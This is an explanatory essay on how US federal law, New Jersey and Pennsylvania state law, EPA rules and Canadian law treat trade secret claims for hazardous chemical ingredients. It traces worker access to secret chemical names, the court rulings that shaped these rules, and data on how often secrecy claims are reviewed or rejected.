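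Otherwise the painter can send the request and the refusal to OSHA. If the manufacturer never replied, the painter can document that and go to OSHA. The director of the local OSHA office reviews the papers with help from government lawyers and may ask either side for more information. OSHA considers whether the manufacturer has supported its claim of secrecy, whether the painter has supported the health need, and whether the painter can keep the name confidential.

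OSHA can cite the manufacturer if the additive is not a genuine trade secret. Even if it is, OSHA can still cite the manufacturer when the painter has a legitimate health need, has signed an agreement and can protect the information. If the manufacturer shows that a signed agreement would not protect the secret well enough, OSHA can further limit the disclosure, but it must still make sure that workers get the health services they need.

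The manufacturer can contest an OSHA citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. If it keeps withholding the chemical's name during the case, a judge may examine the evidence privately to protect the secret. This could take a long time, during which the painter has to keep working, because paragraph (i) gives the manufacturer 30 days to refuse but sets no deadline for OSHA or the judge.

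### What OSHA can see, and what stays secret

A company must give OSHA, on request, any information that the standard requires it to make available, including trade secrets. OSHA does not need a health reason or a confidentiality agreement. The company must make any secrecy claim by the time it hands the information over. Officials must file it securely, and return or destroy it when they have finished. An inspector can therefore check whether a data sheet describes a secret ingredient correctly, even if no worker has asked for the ingredient's name.

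However, paragraph (i) never requires a company to reveal secret details of how it makes a product, such as the temperature of a reaction or the order in which it adds the ingredients. Workers who use the product can usually do without these details. The painter, for example, needs gloves that resist the additive, whatever reaction produced it. Under the standard, any impurities the process leaves behind are part of the substance, so the manufacturer has to consider them when it classifies the hazards.

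### What counts as a trade secret

The standard defines a trade secret as confidential information, such as a formula, process or device, that a business uses and that gives it a chance of an advantage over competitors who do not know or use it. OSHA took this definition from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American common law that the American Law Institute published in 1939. A passage from the *Restatement* is now Appendix E of the standard and is binding. The passage, reprinted in ILPI's *Definition of "Trade Secret" (Mandatory)*, concedes that an exact definition "is not possible" and offers six factors to consider instead:

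1. how widely people outside the business know the information;
2. how widely employees and others involved in the business know it;
3. how much the owner does to guard it;
4. how valuable it is to the owner and its competitors;
5. how much effort or money the owner spent developing it;
6. how easily others could properly acquire or duplicate it.

The additive would probably qualify as a trade secret if the manufacturer had told only a few of its staff its identity and had spent heavily on finding it. Toluene would not, because the whole paint trade knows that thinners contain it. A patented ingredient can't be a secret either, as OSHA noted in 1985, because the inventor has to publish the details to get the patent. Other cases are less clear. The *Restatement* does not rank its six factors, so a manufacturer and a union could apply them to the same ingredient and reach opposite conclusions.

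The *Restatement* limits trade secrets to things a business uses continuously, such as a formula, a machine or a list of specialised customers. It excludes confidential information about single events, such as the terms of a secret bid for a contract, certain employees' salaries or the planned date for bringing out a new model.

The owner of a trade secret can share it with employees who use it, and with others who promise secrecy, without losing legal protection. This makes paragraph (i) workable. If the manufacturer tells the painter the additive's name under a confidentiality agreement, it can still take action against a rival who steals the name. Standard Oil asked OSHA to state this principle in the rule, but OSHA thought it too obvious to include, according to *Comunicación de Riesgos* (1986), the Spanish version of the agency's rule revising the trade secret provisions.

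### The court's ruling on reverse engineering

The original 1983 rule protected more than this. Its definition followed the *Restatement*, but OSHA added in brackets that a trade secret could include a "chemical name or other unique chemical identifier". OSHA later said it had only meant to clarify which secrets companies might have to disclose, but its 1983 explanation had gone further. A rival can often reverse engineer a product by analysing a sample to find out what is in it. OSHA argued that an ingredient's name was still a trade secret if a rival could do this in theory but was not in fact using the information.

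Unions and their allies challenged the definition in *Auchter*, and the Third Circuit agreed with them. State law decides what a trade secret is, and it had not traditionally protected facts that anyone could discover through reverse engineering. The judges found nothing in the Occupational Safety and Health Act that let OSHA protect companies' secrets more strongly than state law did, or weigh workers' health against companies' commercial interests. The court ordered OSHA to write a definition that excluded any chemical identity "readily discoverable through reverse engineering".

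The court suggested that the government could validly require companies to disclose even formulas and processes before selling hazardous products to workplaces, but none of the challengers asked for that much disclosure.

A practical argument also supports the court's ruling. If rivals can identify the additive by sending a sample to a laboratory, leaving its name off the data sheet mainly hides it from people without a laboratory, such as painters. The difficulty is deciding when an ingredient is "readily" identifiable. OSHA has said that an ingredient is more likely to qualify as a secret if identifying it in a complex mixture would take extensive analysis. By that test, companies should be able to claim fewer secrets as laboratory methods improve.

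### Who may ask for the name

The 1983 rule also kept the names of trade secret chemicals from workers. Outside emergencies, only physicians, industrial hygienists (specialists in workplace health hazards), toxicologists and epidemiologists could request them. OSHA gave several reasons for this restriction, and the Third Circuit rejected them all.

OSHA argued that people generally needed professional training to use a chemical's identity. The Steelworkers union pointed to workers without such training who had used chemical names to make their workplaces safer. It added that union safety officers often knew how to use the basic literature and where to get technical help.

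OSHA also thought that workers would be adequately protected if health professionals could get the chemicals' names. But many workers could not find a health professional to act for them until they were already ill. Few local unions employed one, and the court found no substantial evidence that many nonunion workers could get such help in time.

OSHA's last argument was that as more people learn a secret, it becomes harder to keep and leaks become harder to trace. The judges accepted this, but said the dispute was about what type of person could have access, not how many. OSHA had no evidence that workers were more likely to break a confidentiality agreement than the same number of health professionals.

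Letting workers ask increases the number of people who may learn a secret, but the other conditions limit that number, and a worker who was merely curious would still not be given the information. The court upheld the requirement for a written request, which gives OSHA a record to judge if the two sides disagree. It also upheld confidentiality agreements, including the clauses on damages, as a well-accepted way to share secrets while protecting their owners.

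One of the three judges, James McGirr Kelly, dissented on this point. Kelly saw "little, if any, benefit" in giving secret names to workers or their agents, and thought that health professionals could advise them best. Kelly also argued that Congress had made OSHA something like a trustee for the owners of trade secrets, so the agency had to consider their interests when writing its rules. According to the dissent, the majority had given access to everyone in the workplace who would sign a confidentiality statement. This overstates the ruling, since a worker must also show a health need. Kelly's point about expertise is more persuasive. A painter who learns the additive's name may well have to ask a doctor or hygienist what it means. But the need for advice doesn't explain why painters should have to find an adviser before they can ask for the name.

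### How OSHA carried out the ruling

OSHA did not appeal. On 27 November 1985, two days after manufacturers' first deadline under the standard, it published an interim rule that took effect almost immediately. The rule deleted the words in brackets, added the *Restatement* passage as an appendix, and gave workers and their designated representatives access to secret identities on the same terms as health professionals. The court had mentioned only workers and their unions, but OSHA chose the broader term "designated representatives" so that workers without a union could also have someone act for them.

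OSHA predicted that the change would lead to between 11,000 and 21,000 extra requests a year, which would cost companies $1.7 million to $2.5 million, or less than 2% of what the standard already cost. The forecast was largely guesswork. OSHA assumed, for example, that four to eight of every thousand production workers in the chemical industry would make a request each year. It expected few requests because, under its separate rule on exposure and medical records, it issued only about 20 citations a year after workers complained that employers had refused them information. But that figure includes only refusals that OSHA acted on, so it is a poor measure of how often workers ask.

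The agency then invited comments, and issued the final version on 30 September 1986. The Chemical Manufacturers Association argued that customers' workers, unlike a company's own employees, have no natural interest in protecting its secrets. Several commenters wanted the customer, as the worker's employer, to sign the confidentiality agreement too. OSHA refused, because many employers would not want to be liable for a secret they had never asked for, and their workers would then be unable to get it. Under that proposal, the painter in the example would have needed a signature from the contractor, who merely buys the thinner.

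Dow Chemical suggested that once a union had obtained a secret, individual workers should not be able to request it for the same purpose. OSHA rejected this as well, since it would have taken a right away from individuals, though it hoped unions would combine similar requests. It also rejected Public Citizen's proposal to bar confidentiality agreements that stop workers from sharing a chemical's name with others who have a similar need. OSHA said that neither the court's decision nor the evidence supported the change, which is why the painter's workmate has to write a separate letter.

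From 30 October 1986, OSHA also allowed occupational health nurses to request the names of secret chemicals. All 32 comments on the proposal supported it. Nurses were often the only health professionals at a plant, and it would have been odd to let a worker request a secret name but not the nurse treating that worker.

Another commenter wanted workers to give clear and convincing proof of a real need, based on a genuine risk to their health or safety. OSHA answered that the standard was meant to prevent illness and injury, so it made no sense to wait until workers could show they were already at risk.

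## How did state right-to-know laws differ from the federal standard?

Under the federal standard, a company that makes paint thinner decides for itself whether an additive is a trade secret, and it doesn't have to tell any official unless someone objects. New Jersey passed a different kind of law in 1983, a few months before OSHA published its rule. The state's *Worker and Community Right to Know Act*, as published by the New Jersey Department of Health and Senior Services, requires employers to report their hazardous substances to the government, which keeps the trade secrets confidential and shows the rest to anyone who asks.

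The legislature declared that people have "an inherent right to know the full range of the risks they face" when they decide where to work and live. It also wanted firefighters and police to know what was in a building before an emergency. OSHA's authority covers only workplace safety, so it could not have written a rule for neighbours or fire departments. This difference in purpose later determined which parts of the Act survived in court.

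### What employers report, and to whom

The federal standard relies on manufacturers to determine which chemicals are hazardous, while in New Jersey state officials do this. The environmental department lists substances that threaten the public or the environment. The health department keeps a longer workplace list, which adds the toxic substances OSHA regulates individually and any others that scientific evidence shows are dangerous to workers.

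The health department also writes a fact sheet describing each substance's effects in nontechnical language. It had written 1,034 by July 1992, according to a campaign packet that Nogaki (1993) sent to a legislator. Nogaki co-chaired a coalition of 160 labour, firefighter, community and health groups that supported the Act.

Employers fill in two surveys based on the lists. In the workplace survey, they report every listed substance on the site, and they send copies to the state and county health departments and the local fire department and police. The more detailed environmental survey covers how much of each substance came in, how much the plant used, how much left in products, how much escaped into the air or water, and who hauled away the waste. It goes to the environmental department and the county, and the relevant parts go to the fire department and police.

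The state keeps both surveys for 30 years. Anyone may request a copy in writing, and the state must send it within 30 days. If an employee of the plant makes the request, the state must keep it confidential, so workers can find out what is on the site without their employer learning who asked.

Workers can also ask the employer directly, and the employer must provide the surveys and fact sheets within five working days. An employee whose written request goes unanswered may refuse to work with the substance without losing pay. Employers must also tell job applicants, before hiring them, that this information is available. Under the federal standard, workers get nothing until they start the job.

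An employer may not know what is in a product it buys. Suppose a county highway department sprays its equipment with a thinner whose manufacturer will not name the ingredients. The county must first ask the supplier for them twice, under the health department's *Worker and Community Right to Know Act Rules* (2010). If that fails, the county can list the thinner by its trade name, and the state must then get the chemical names from the supplier. OSHA has no comparable duty.

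This requires a good deal of work from the state, which funds it by charging employers an annual fee of up to $4 per employee, with a minimum of $75.

### A name on every container

The Act requires employers to label each container of a hazardous substance with its chemical name and its Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) number, a unique number for each chemical. A broader rule, known as universal labelling, covers nearly every container on the site, even one that holds only water. For a mixture, the label must identify the five most abundant substances, though the employer can usually leave out any below 1%.

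A New Jersey factory that makes the thinner would have to name the toluene on each drum's label. Unless it claimed a trade secret, it would probably have to name the additive too, because at 8% of the mixture the additive is likely to be one of the five main ingredients.

In the 1980s, the federal label had to warn of a product's hazards but could identify its contents by a trade name, while New Jersey's label had to give their exact names but did not need a warning. A painter would probably learn more from "keep away from flames" than from a CAS number, while a toxicologist or a poison centre could do more with the number. The two labels therefore work better together than either does alone.

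When every container must be labelled, even those holding harmless substances, a missing label is always a mistake. If only hazardous containers need labels, workers can't tell whether an unlabelled drum is safe or whether somebody forgot the label. Nogaki's packet includes an anecdote about a worker at a water treatment plant who had once reached into what looked like water and been burned by acid. The worker was delighted to hear that even drums of water needed labels.

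Research laboratories may use codes in place of names. Workers must be able to look up the codes close to where they work, without management's permission or help.

### How a company registers a secret

New Jersey judges trade secrets by much the same six factors as the federal standard, but it is stricter about chemical names. An employer can claim a chemical's name as a trade secret only if it can establish that its competitors do not know the substance. It also cannot claim the name of any substance on the state's list of special health hazards, which includes substances that cause cancer or birth defects and some that burn or explode. The federal standard has no such list, so a company can withhold a carcinogen's name as long as it discloses the danger.

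Under section 15 of the Act, reproduced in New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Trade secret claim* (2013), a company that wants to keep the additive off its survey must file a claim within 90 days of receiving the form. It sends the state two copies of the survey, one with the additive's name concealed and one with the name included. The copy with the name goes in an envelope marked "Confidential", which officials must keep in a locked file or room. The copies for the county, the fire department, the police and the factory's own files also have the name concealed.

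To keep a chemical's name off its drums, the company files a claim with the health department, which issues a trade secret registry number. The company prints the number on each drum in place of the name. If the chemical is hazardous, the state still supplies a fact sheet on it, but without revealing its identity.

The state doesn't have to rule on a trade secret claim until somebody asks for the information, though it may rule earlier. According to the 2010 rules, anyone can ask without giving a health reason, and the state keeps employees' names confidential. The health department normally has 120 days to decide.

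If the department rejects the claim, the company has 45 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, where it must prove the claim is valid. The department then has 45 days to accept, reject or change the judge's recommendation. If the company loses again, it has another 45 days to notify the department that it has gone to court. The time limits add up to 255 days, not counting the hearing or any court case, and the name stays secret throughout. If the company finally loses, the name goes onto the public survey and the drums.

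The painter with the rash could start this procedure more easily than the federal one, because the painter wouldn't have to explain why other information would not do. But the state decides only whether the additive is a genuine secret. If so, the painter cannot learn its identity, however good the health reason, because the Act has no equivalent of the federal confidentiality agreement for workers.

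The state must give a chemical's secret name to a physician or osteopath who needs it for diagnosis or treatment and signs a confidentiality agreement, even if nobody has yet ruled on the trade secret claim. In an emergency, an official may read the agreement over the telephone and let the doctor sign it within 72 hours.

Having the state hold the name could matter when a company is uncooperative. In a letter in Nogaki's packet, Steven Marcus, the director of New Jersey's poison centre, recalled a Connecticut company that refused to give the ingredients of a product. The company eventually told the centre but forbade the centre to tell the doctor treating the patient. When the centre told the doctor anyway, the company complained to the Department of Labor, which sided with the centre.

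Officials, state contractors, doctors and local emergency staff who knowingly leak a trade secret commit a crime of the third degree. Under the federal standard, a worker who leaks a chemical's name mainly risks owing damages under a contract. The heavier penalty makes some sense, because the state may hold the secrets of hundreds of companies. The state's rules also require officials to log everyone who uses the documents, and normally forbid them to discuss a trade secret claim by telephone or email.

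A company can use the procedure to keep the name of a stored ingredient from competitors, but not to hide information about what its factory releases into the air or other emissions.

By 2010 the health department had loosened the filing requirement for labels. A company could notify the department that it intended to conceal names, assign its own registry numbers, and keep the list of names on site or at its corporate offices. It had to certify that the list existed and give an emergency telephone number. An inspector could see where the company kept the list and how its filing system worked, but normally not the names. The department could still demand the names, usually within 30 days, to judge a claim or respond to an emergency. *Purpose* (2024), a provision of the New Jersey Administrative Code on the environmental department's trade secret rules, likewise referred to claims that employers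 had "filed or maintained".

So for many labels, the state now has a record that a secret exists but not the secret itself. This arrangement costs less and reduces the damage a leak could do. But if the company's emergency contact doesn't answer the phone, the state may have no chemical name to give the doctor.

### Pennsylvania's survey on request

Pennsylvania's right-to-know law resembled New Jersey's but left more of the information with employers until someone asked for it. The Third Circuit described the law in *Manufacturers Association of Tri-County v. Knepper* (1986), reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter.

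Pennsylvania required every employer to complete a survey of its hazardous substances and update it every two years, but did not require employers to submit it automatically. If anyone in Pennsylvania requested a survey in writing, the state required the employer to send a copy within 20 days, then forwarded it to the requester and kept a copy on file. Police and fire departments could ask the employer directly. The state avoided storing thousands of surveys that might never be read, but its officials had no survey to consult until the employer responded.

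Pennsylvania also required employers to post a list of hazardous substances in each workplace, where workers would see it without asking. Its other main requirement was a fuller data sheet, on which suppliers had to name every chemical that made up at least 3% of a product, every hazardous one at 1% or more, and every "special hazardous substance" at 0.01% or more. Setting the lowest threshold for the most dangerous ingredients seems better designed than New Jersey's rule for mixtures, under which a universal label could omit a potent ingredient because five others were more abundant.

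### What the courts left to the states

Companies soon argued that the federal standard preempted, or displaced, these laws. The Occupational Safety and Health Act lets a state regulate any workplace safety issue that has no federal standard. Once OSHA has issued a standard, the state needs the agency's approval for its own plan.

Before 1983, no federal hazard communication standard existed to preempt state right-to-know laws. A federal court upheld West Virginia's law in 1982 for this reason, as Horowitz (1990) recounts in *OSH Act Hazard Communication Standard Preemption of State Right to Know Laws*. The industry had pointed to an existing OSHA standard, but the court found that it dealt with exposure levels, not with telling workers about hazards.

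In *Auchter*, the 1985 case that also led to changes in the federal trade secret rules, the Third Circuit held that OSHA's 1983 standard displaced state laws on disclosure to manufacturing employees unless the state had an approved plan. Neither New Jersey nor Pennsylvania had one. But their laws also covered disclosure to firefighters and neighbours, and *Auchter* did not settle whether the standard displaced those parts too.

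The Third Circuit took up that question in October 1985, in *New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey*. Business groups, chemical companies and fragrance makers asked the court to strike down the whole New Jersey Act. The court examined whether each section's main purpose was to protect workers. For manufacturing, it struck down the workplace survey because the survey was mainly for workers, but upheld the environmental survey, the state's lists and the state's trade secret procedure. It also held that the trade secret procedure was not an unconstitutional taking of property. Outside manufacturing, where there was not yet a federal standard, the court upheld the whole Act.

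*Knepper* applied the same test to Pennsylvania a year later and reached a different result on surveys. New Jersey had separate surveys for workplace and environmental hazards, so the court could strike down one and keep the other. Pennsylvania had a single survey that served both workers and the public, and the court upheld all of it. The court also upheld the requirements for suppliers' labels and data sheets. But in manufacturing, it struck down the requirements to post the list in the workplace, explain data sheets to employees, and train them on workplace hazards.

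As a result, a state could make a factory tell the fire department about a chemical but could not make it post the same information for employees working near the chemical. The court said the federal standard already protected those workers. That is mostly true, although the standard left out some of what the states had tried to give them.

The dispute over New Jersey's labels took longer to settle. The companies argued that state labels would confuse workers or obscure the federal warnings, and the Third Circuit sent the question back for trial. After hearing experts from both sides, the trial judge found that drums already carried many labels, and that employers could avoid confusion by putting the state's information in a box or under its own heading. The Third Circuit accepted these findings in 1989 in its second *Hughey* decision, available on Justia as *New Jersey Chamber of Commerce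 v. Hughey*.

The court upheld universal labelling because it saw the labels as information for firefighters, police and the public. New Jersey lost only its separate requirement to label substances that were hazardous in the workplace but not on the environmental list. The loss made little practical difference because the universal rule covered most of the same containers. The judges acknowledged that universal labelling could reasonably be read as protecting workers too, but said the 1985 decision bound them.

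Other courts did not have to follow this approach. According to Horowitz, in a 1986 case about the city of Akron, the Sixth Circuit declined to consider a law's primary purpose and gave more weight to uniform national rules. How much a state could require therefore depended partly on which federal court heard the case.

The labels proved workable in at least some factories. Nogaki's packet includes a state list from October 1992 of nearly 200 inspected private workplaces that complied with the labelling rules, including sites owned by Exxon and Shell, whose chemical divisions had fought the law in court. Workplaces that failed are not on the list, so the compliance rate can't be calculated from it. The coalition was circulating the list to oppose a bill that it said would have ended universal labelling and let companies claim cancer-causing substances as trade secrets. In 2003 the Act still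 required universal labelling and banned such claims.

### Who the New Jersey rules cover now

In 1987, OSHA extended the federal standard beyond manufacturing, which weakened New Jersey's position on other private employers. The 1989 court did not rule on those employers because the companies had not raised the issue in time. The New Jersey Administrative Code now exempts private employers covered by the Act from the Act's workplace requirements, but they must still send a community survey to the environmental department and label all their containers.

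State and local government workers in New Jersey have kept much more of the state law's protection than private workers have. Federal OSHA has no authority over their employers, so a separate state programme covers their safety, according to OSHA's *State Plans*. Public employers must still complete the workplace survey, with a full inventory every five years, under the code's *General provisions* (2024). Painters in a county highway department come under the state's workplace rules, while those at a private car repair shop have the federal standard plus New Jersey's labels. A contractor's painters on a building site get only the federal standard, because the state Act does not cover private construction firms.

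The New Jersey Department of Health readopted these rules in January 2025, and they remain in force until January 2032, according to its *Notice of Readoption* (2025).

### Leaving the secret with the company, or registering it

Under the federal standard, a company keeps its secret until somebody asks for it, so the government doesn't have to guard thousands of formulas. But OSHA has no register of trade secret claims, so it cannot readily tell how many exist or which companies make the most.

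New Jersey's original design put each trade secret claim on record from the start, so officials could examine it before anyone fell ill, and doctors did not have to depend on the company's goodwill. But workers could never learn a secret chemical's name, even though they could challenge the claim. A state could keep a register of claims and still disclose names in confidence to workers who need them, as the federal standard does.

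Unlike the federal standard, the register also lets the community challenge trade secret claims. Someone who lives beside the thinner factory can get its survey, see that the company has withheld a chemical's name, and ask the state to decide whether the secret is genuine. Under the federal standard, a neighbour who isn't exposed at work has no right even to the data sheet.

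## Who checks whether a trade secret claim is true?

Under the Hazard Communication Standard, officials normally look into a trade secret claim only if someone complains. Two other American laws make companies send in evidence when they claim secrecy, and in Canada a public body reviews the claims. Records from these systems give some idea of how often companies claim secrecy they aren't entitled to.

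### Claims that nobody reviews

American suppliers don't have to register the trade secrets they leave off data sheets, as Taylor notes in *Canadian trade secret exemption basics for workplace hazardous products* (2020), so nobody knows how many of these omissions OSHA would reject if it checked them.

The best evidence comes from the early history of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 law under which companies send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about chemicals, including a notice before they make a new one. Companies can mark parts of these submissions as confidential business information, which includes trade secrets. For decades, they often only had to tick a box to do this.

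In 1992 the consultancy Hampshire Research Associates studied these claims for EPA, using the agency's internal records from 1979 to 1990. *Worse than we thought*, Denison's 2010 article for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), summarises the results. Companies had claimed confidentiality for at least half of all the information they sent. They made such claims in more than 90% of notices about new chemicals and in more than 20% of health and safety studies, which the Act expressly excludes from protection.

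Until 1982, EPA required companies to justify confidentiality claims about new chemicals when they submitted the claims. In those first four years, about 70% of the notices claimed the chemical's identity as confidential. EPA then dropped the requirement, and the figure rose to 92% by 1990. The policy change probably explains only part of the rise, because companies were also learning that EPA hardly ever challenged their claims. Companies faced no penalty for false claims, while EPA staff risked prosecution for wrongly releasing information claimed as confidential, even if it had never qualified for protection.

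In 1990 EPA finally tested some confidentiality claims by challenging every one in a large group of health and safety submissions. In every case, the company withdrew or narrowed the claim. One company had concealed its name and the name of a chemical that might pose a substantial risk. When asked why, it said the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" while it did more research. As Denison more or less says, this is a public relations concern, and it has nothing to do with competitors.

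The pilot did not last long. Denison cites a 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In it, an EPA official said the agency was reviewing only about 14 claims a year. Companies withdrew nearly all the claims that EPA challenged.

These results are damning, but they don't show that nearly all claims were false. The 1990 pilot covered health and safety data, where companies had the weakest legal case. EPA usually challenged other claims only when somebody requested the information, so the 14 a year it challenged weren't typical either. And some companies may have dropped sound claims because defending them would have cost more than the secrets were worth.

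### Evidence with every claim

Congress tried a stricter approach in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Under this law, companies tell state and local officials and the fire department about hazardous chemicals on their sites. Many factories must also report their toxic releases each year for a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Section 322 lets a company withhold only a chemical's specific identity from most of these reports. A company can't withhold the identity when it notifies officials of an emergency release, according to EPA (2022).

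Suppose the factory that makes the paint thinner stores enough of its secret additive to have to report it. The fire department gets a report with only a general name for the additive, such as the class of chemicals it belongs to. EPA gets the real name, along with a form of six questions on which the factory has to show that:

- it has told nobody the name except officials, its own employees and people bound by a confidentiality agreement, and it takes reasonable care to protect the secret;
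- no other federal or state law requires it to make the name public;
- disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position;
- competitors could not readily discover the name through reverse engineering.

This is a tougher test than the six unranked factors in the Hazard Communication Standard, because a claim must meet all four conditions. A senior manager has to certify the claim, and the company can be fined for a frivolous one. The factory also prepares a second copy of the form with the secrets removed, so the public can read its reasons for the claim.

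Very few companies make these claims. In 1988, the first year of the Toxics Release Inventory, they made 23 claims on more than 70,000 forms, or about 0.03%, according to Denison. The Cry Wolf Project quotes a slightly different count, 28 facilities out of more than 19,000. It compares this with a January 1988 warning, before the first reports were due, that having to share trade secrets with EPA might "ruin many businesses".

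More recently, EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of the Information Collection Procedure for Emergency Planning* reports that companies made 849 claims for the years 2018 to 2020, 824 for chemicals stored on site and 25 for the Toxics Release Inventory. That total overstates the number of secrets because companies have to renew these claims every year, so one chemical could account for three of them.

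PRIA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a summary of a June EPA notice, reports that EPA now expects 55 facilities to spend 7,021 hours a year on trade secret claims. If EPA still allows 9.5 hours per claim, that comes to about 740 claims a year, up from 283. According to another EPA notice, about 469,000 facilities have to report stored chemicals, so only about one in 8,500 claims a trade secret.

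Cost probably isn't the main reason for such a low number, since EPA estimates that a claim costs $583, and companies it consulted reported spending between nine minutes and four hours on each chemical. Companies must also give reasons, get a manager's signature and risk a fine, which may well deter weak claims. But they may also have less to hide, because the Toxics Release Inventory covers a published list of known pollutants, while a notice under the Toxic Substances Control Act often describes a chemical that the company has just invented. So the gap between 0.03% and more than 90% exaggerates how much difference asking for evidence makes.

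The low number also doesn't show that the remaining claims are true, because almost nobody has checked them. Anyone can petition EPA to review a claim. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether the company's reasons would be sufficient if they were true. If they would be, the company then has 30 days to supply supporting evidence. But EPA has received only two petitions, one in 1989 about a single claim and one in 1990 about ten claims from one facility. EPA can also start a review itself, but it has never done so for a chemical stored on site. It carried out no full reviews of any kind in the three years before it wrote the statement, though it had predicted three a year in several earlier statements.

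In practice, section 322 has much the same weakness as OSHA's rule. Companies have to write down their reasons for secrecy, which is useful, but whether anyone checks those reasons still depends on an outsider taking an interest. A neighbour who sees a general chemical name on a factory's report has little way of telling whether the secrecy claim is worth challenging with a petition.

### Reviews with a deadline

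In 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to make EPA check confidentiality claims. Companies now generally have to support a claim when they make it. EPA must review any claim that conceals the identity of a chemical already on the market within 90 days of receiving it. It must also review at least a quarter of the other claims, apart from some exempt kinds. According to EPA, the agency must explain any rejection in writing, and the company can appeal to a federal district court.

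EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received between June 2016 and April 2025. The agency had made final decisions in 10,693 cases. It approved every claim it reviewed in 61% of those cases, denied every claim in 28%, and approved some and denied others in 11%. Companies withdrew their claims in another 573 cases.

Even when companies had to give reasons and knew EPA might check, EPA denied at least part of the claim in about two cases out of five. These cases are the largest set of reviewed claims in any of the systems, and they suggest overclaiming is common. But a denial doesn't prove that the information was public or worthless, because a company with a real secret can lose by filling in the form badly or leaving out the evidence.

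The rate also varies a good deal with the cases EPA is working on. In an earlier EPA count, from a copy of its website saved in January 2021, 38% of 1,581 decisions were complete denials. But EDF found that EPA had approved 97.8% of one batch of claims in whole or in part. EDF complained that EPA had given the same one-sentence reason for 608 of the approvals, that the company had met the legal requirements and adequately supported its claims. An outsider can't tell from that sentence how closely EPA examined a claim.

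EPA has also fallen well behind on its reviews. It lists 17,364 cases as still under review, but that conflicts with its stated total of 25,027, because it had already dealt with about 17,500. If the total is right, about 7,500 cases were waiting. By either count, the information in thousands of cases stayed confidential while they awaited review.

The amended Act also makes most claims expire after ten years, a check that takes much less work. The first claims began to expire in June 2026, and EPA (2026) started publishing lists of them in April. A company that wants to keep its secret must request an extension at least 30 days before the claim expires. Otherwise EPA no longer has to protect the information and may publish it without further warning. This should remove claims that companies no longer care about, but it does little about a false claim that a company is determined to keep.

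### Canada's reviewers

Canada went further in 1987 by creating the Hazardous Materials Information Review Commission to judge trade secret claims on workplace data sheets. Labour, industry and government agreed on its design. The commission's claims are the closest match to those American manufacturers make under OSHA's rule, since they involve the same kind of document and often the same companies. About half the claims in 2008–09 came from American suppliers.

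To sell the paint thinner in Canada without naming the additive, the manufacturer had to send the commission a fee, its evidence and the data sheet. Staff checked that the application was complete and issued a registry number, usually within days. The manufacturer could then sell the thinner with that number on the sheet in place of the additive's name. The government published a notice so that anyone affected could comment.

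The review came later and had two parts. A screening officer decided whether the additive was a genuine secret. Scientists, who knew what the additive was, compared the rest of the data sheet with current research on the additive's hazards. If the claim failed, the manufacturer had to name the additive or take the thinner off the market. If it succeeded, the exemption lasted three years. Either the manufacturer or an affected worker could appeal to a board with one member each from labour, industry and government.

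The screening officers rejected almost no claims. In 1998–99, the commission decided 143 claims and found every one valid, according to its publication *The Year at a Glance*. The Hazardous Materials Information Review Commission's *Workers' right to know versus trade secret protection* (2006) reports that the commission decided 298 claims in 2005–06 and rejected two. Companies withdrew another 73 claims that year. Some may have expected to lose, while others may have stopped selling the product. Even if every withdrawn claim was invalid, about four out of five claims that year were valid.

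But the scientists found only 12 of the 298 data sheets free of faults, with an average of 8.7 faults per claim. About 95% of the sheets the commission had checked since it began this work in 1990–91 broke the rules in some way.

Some of these faults were clerical. The commission's *MSDS Violations*, which covers the two years to March 2005, lists 279 cases in which a sheet lacked the date or the preparer's name or telephone number. Other faults could have hurt someone. Sheets failed to describe the effects of long-term exposure properly in 270 cases, and in 177 cases the reviewers told companies to remove advice to give water to a person who had swallowed the product.

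The commission acknowledged that its sheets were not a random sample of the roughly 750,000 in use in Canada, but it thought they were broadly typical. That is plausible, though products with secret ingredients may be more complicated than most, and American suppliers may have known Canadian rules less well than their own.

For workers, these errors matter more than the handful of false claims. The case for letting a manufacturer hide an ingredient is that the data sheet will still give the hazards and precautions. In Canada, nearly all the sheets were defective, although nearly all the secrets were genuine. An official who confirmed only that the thinner's additive was a real secret would not have helped a painter whose data sheet gave the wrong first aid advice.

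Reviews seem to have improved the sheets. The Hazardous Materials Information Review Commission's *Annual Report 2008-09* (2009) gives an average of 6.7 faults for new claims and 3.5 for claims companies refiled after an earlier approval. The overall average had fallen to 5.7, which the commission attributed partly to better guidance for companies and partly to newer sheets in the queue.

But the system was slow. Until the late 1990s, companies could wait up to five years for a result, and workers kept using the uncorrected sheets in the meantime. At the end of March 2006, 708 claims were still pending. Canada therefore passed amendments in 2007 that let a company declare its information confidential with minimal supporting documents. The commission would ask for the full evidence only if someone challenged the claim or it was selected for checking. Companies also got 30 days to correct a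 data sheet voluntarily before the commission issued a formal order.

Health Canada, the federal health department, now runs the system. It still judges whether each claim is valid, but it no longer examines every data sheet in depth. *Confidential Business Information (CBI)*, a guide to the Canadian rules, explains that the department ranks products by their risk to workers and picks some for closer review, along with a random sample. Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Workplace Hazardous Products Program 2014-15 to 2018-19* credits the changes with significant progress on the backlog, but found that suppliers' compliance with the rules on labels and data sheets was low. The old reviews caught many errors, so checking fewer sheets looks like a real loss, even if it was the only affordable option.

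The public can at least see who is claiming trade secrets. Health Canada's *List of claims and exemptions under the Hazardous Materials Information Review Act* had 3,481 entries in June 2026, each listing the company, product, claim status and expiry date.

### The case for letting companies decide

Canada's low rejection rate is also the best argument against reviewing every claim. If 296 of 298 claims are valid, officials spend most of their time confirming what companies have already told them.

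The commission spent about C$2.9 million in 2005–06, or roughly C$9,600 for each claim it decided, though this also paid for the scientific reviews. Fees covered only a fifth of the cost. EPA expected to spend about $54,000 a year on all the section 322 claims, or around $190 each, because it mostly files them. OSHA spends nothing on a claim until somebody disputes it.

Companies can also act faster when they don't need permission. A manufacturer that changes an ingredient in its thinner can issue a new American data sheet the same day. The advantage over Canada's system is smaller than it first appears, though, because companies there can sell a product as soon as they have a registry number. Delay is a serious objection to reviewing claims before a sale, but a weaker one to reviewing them afterwards.

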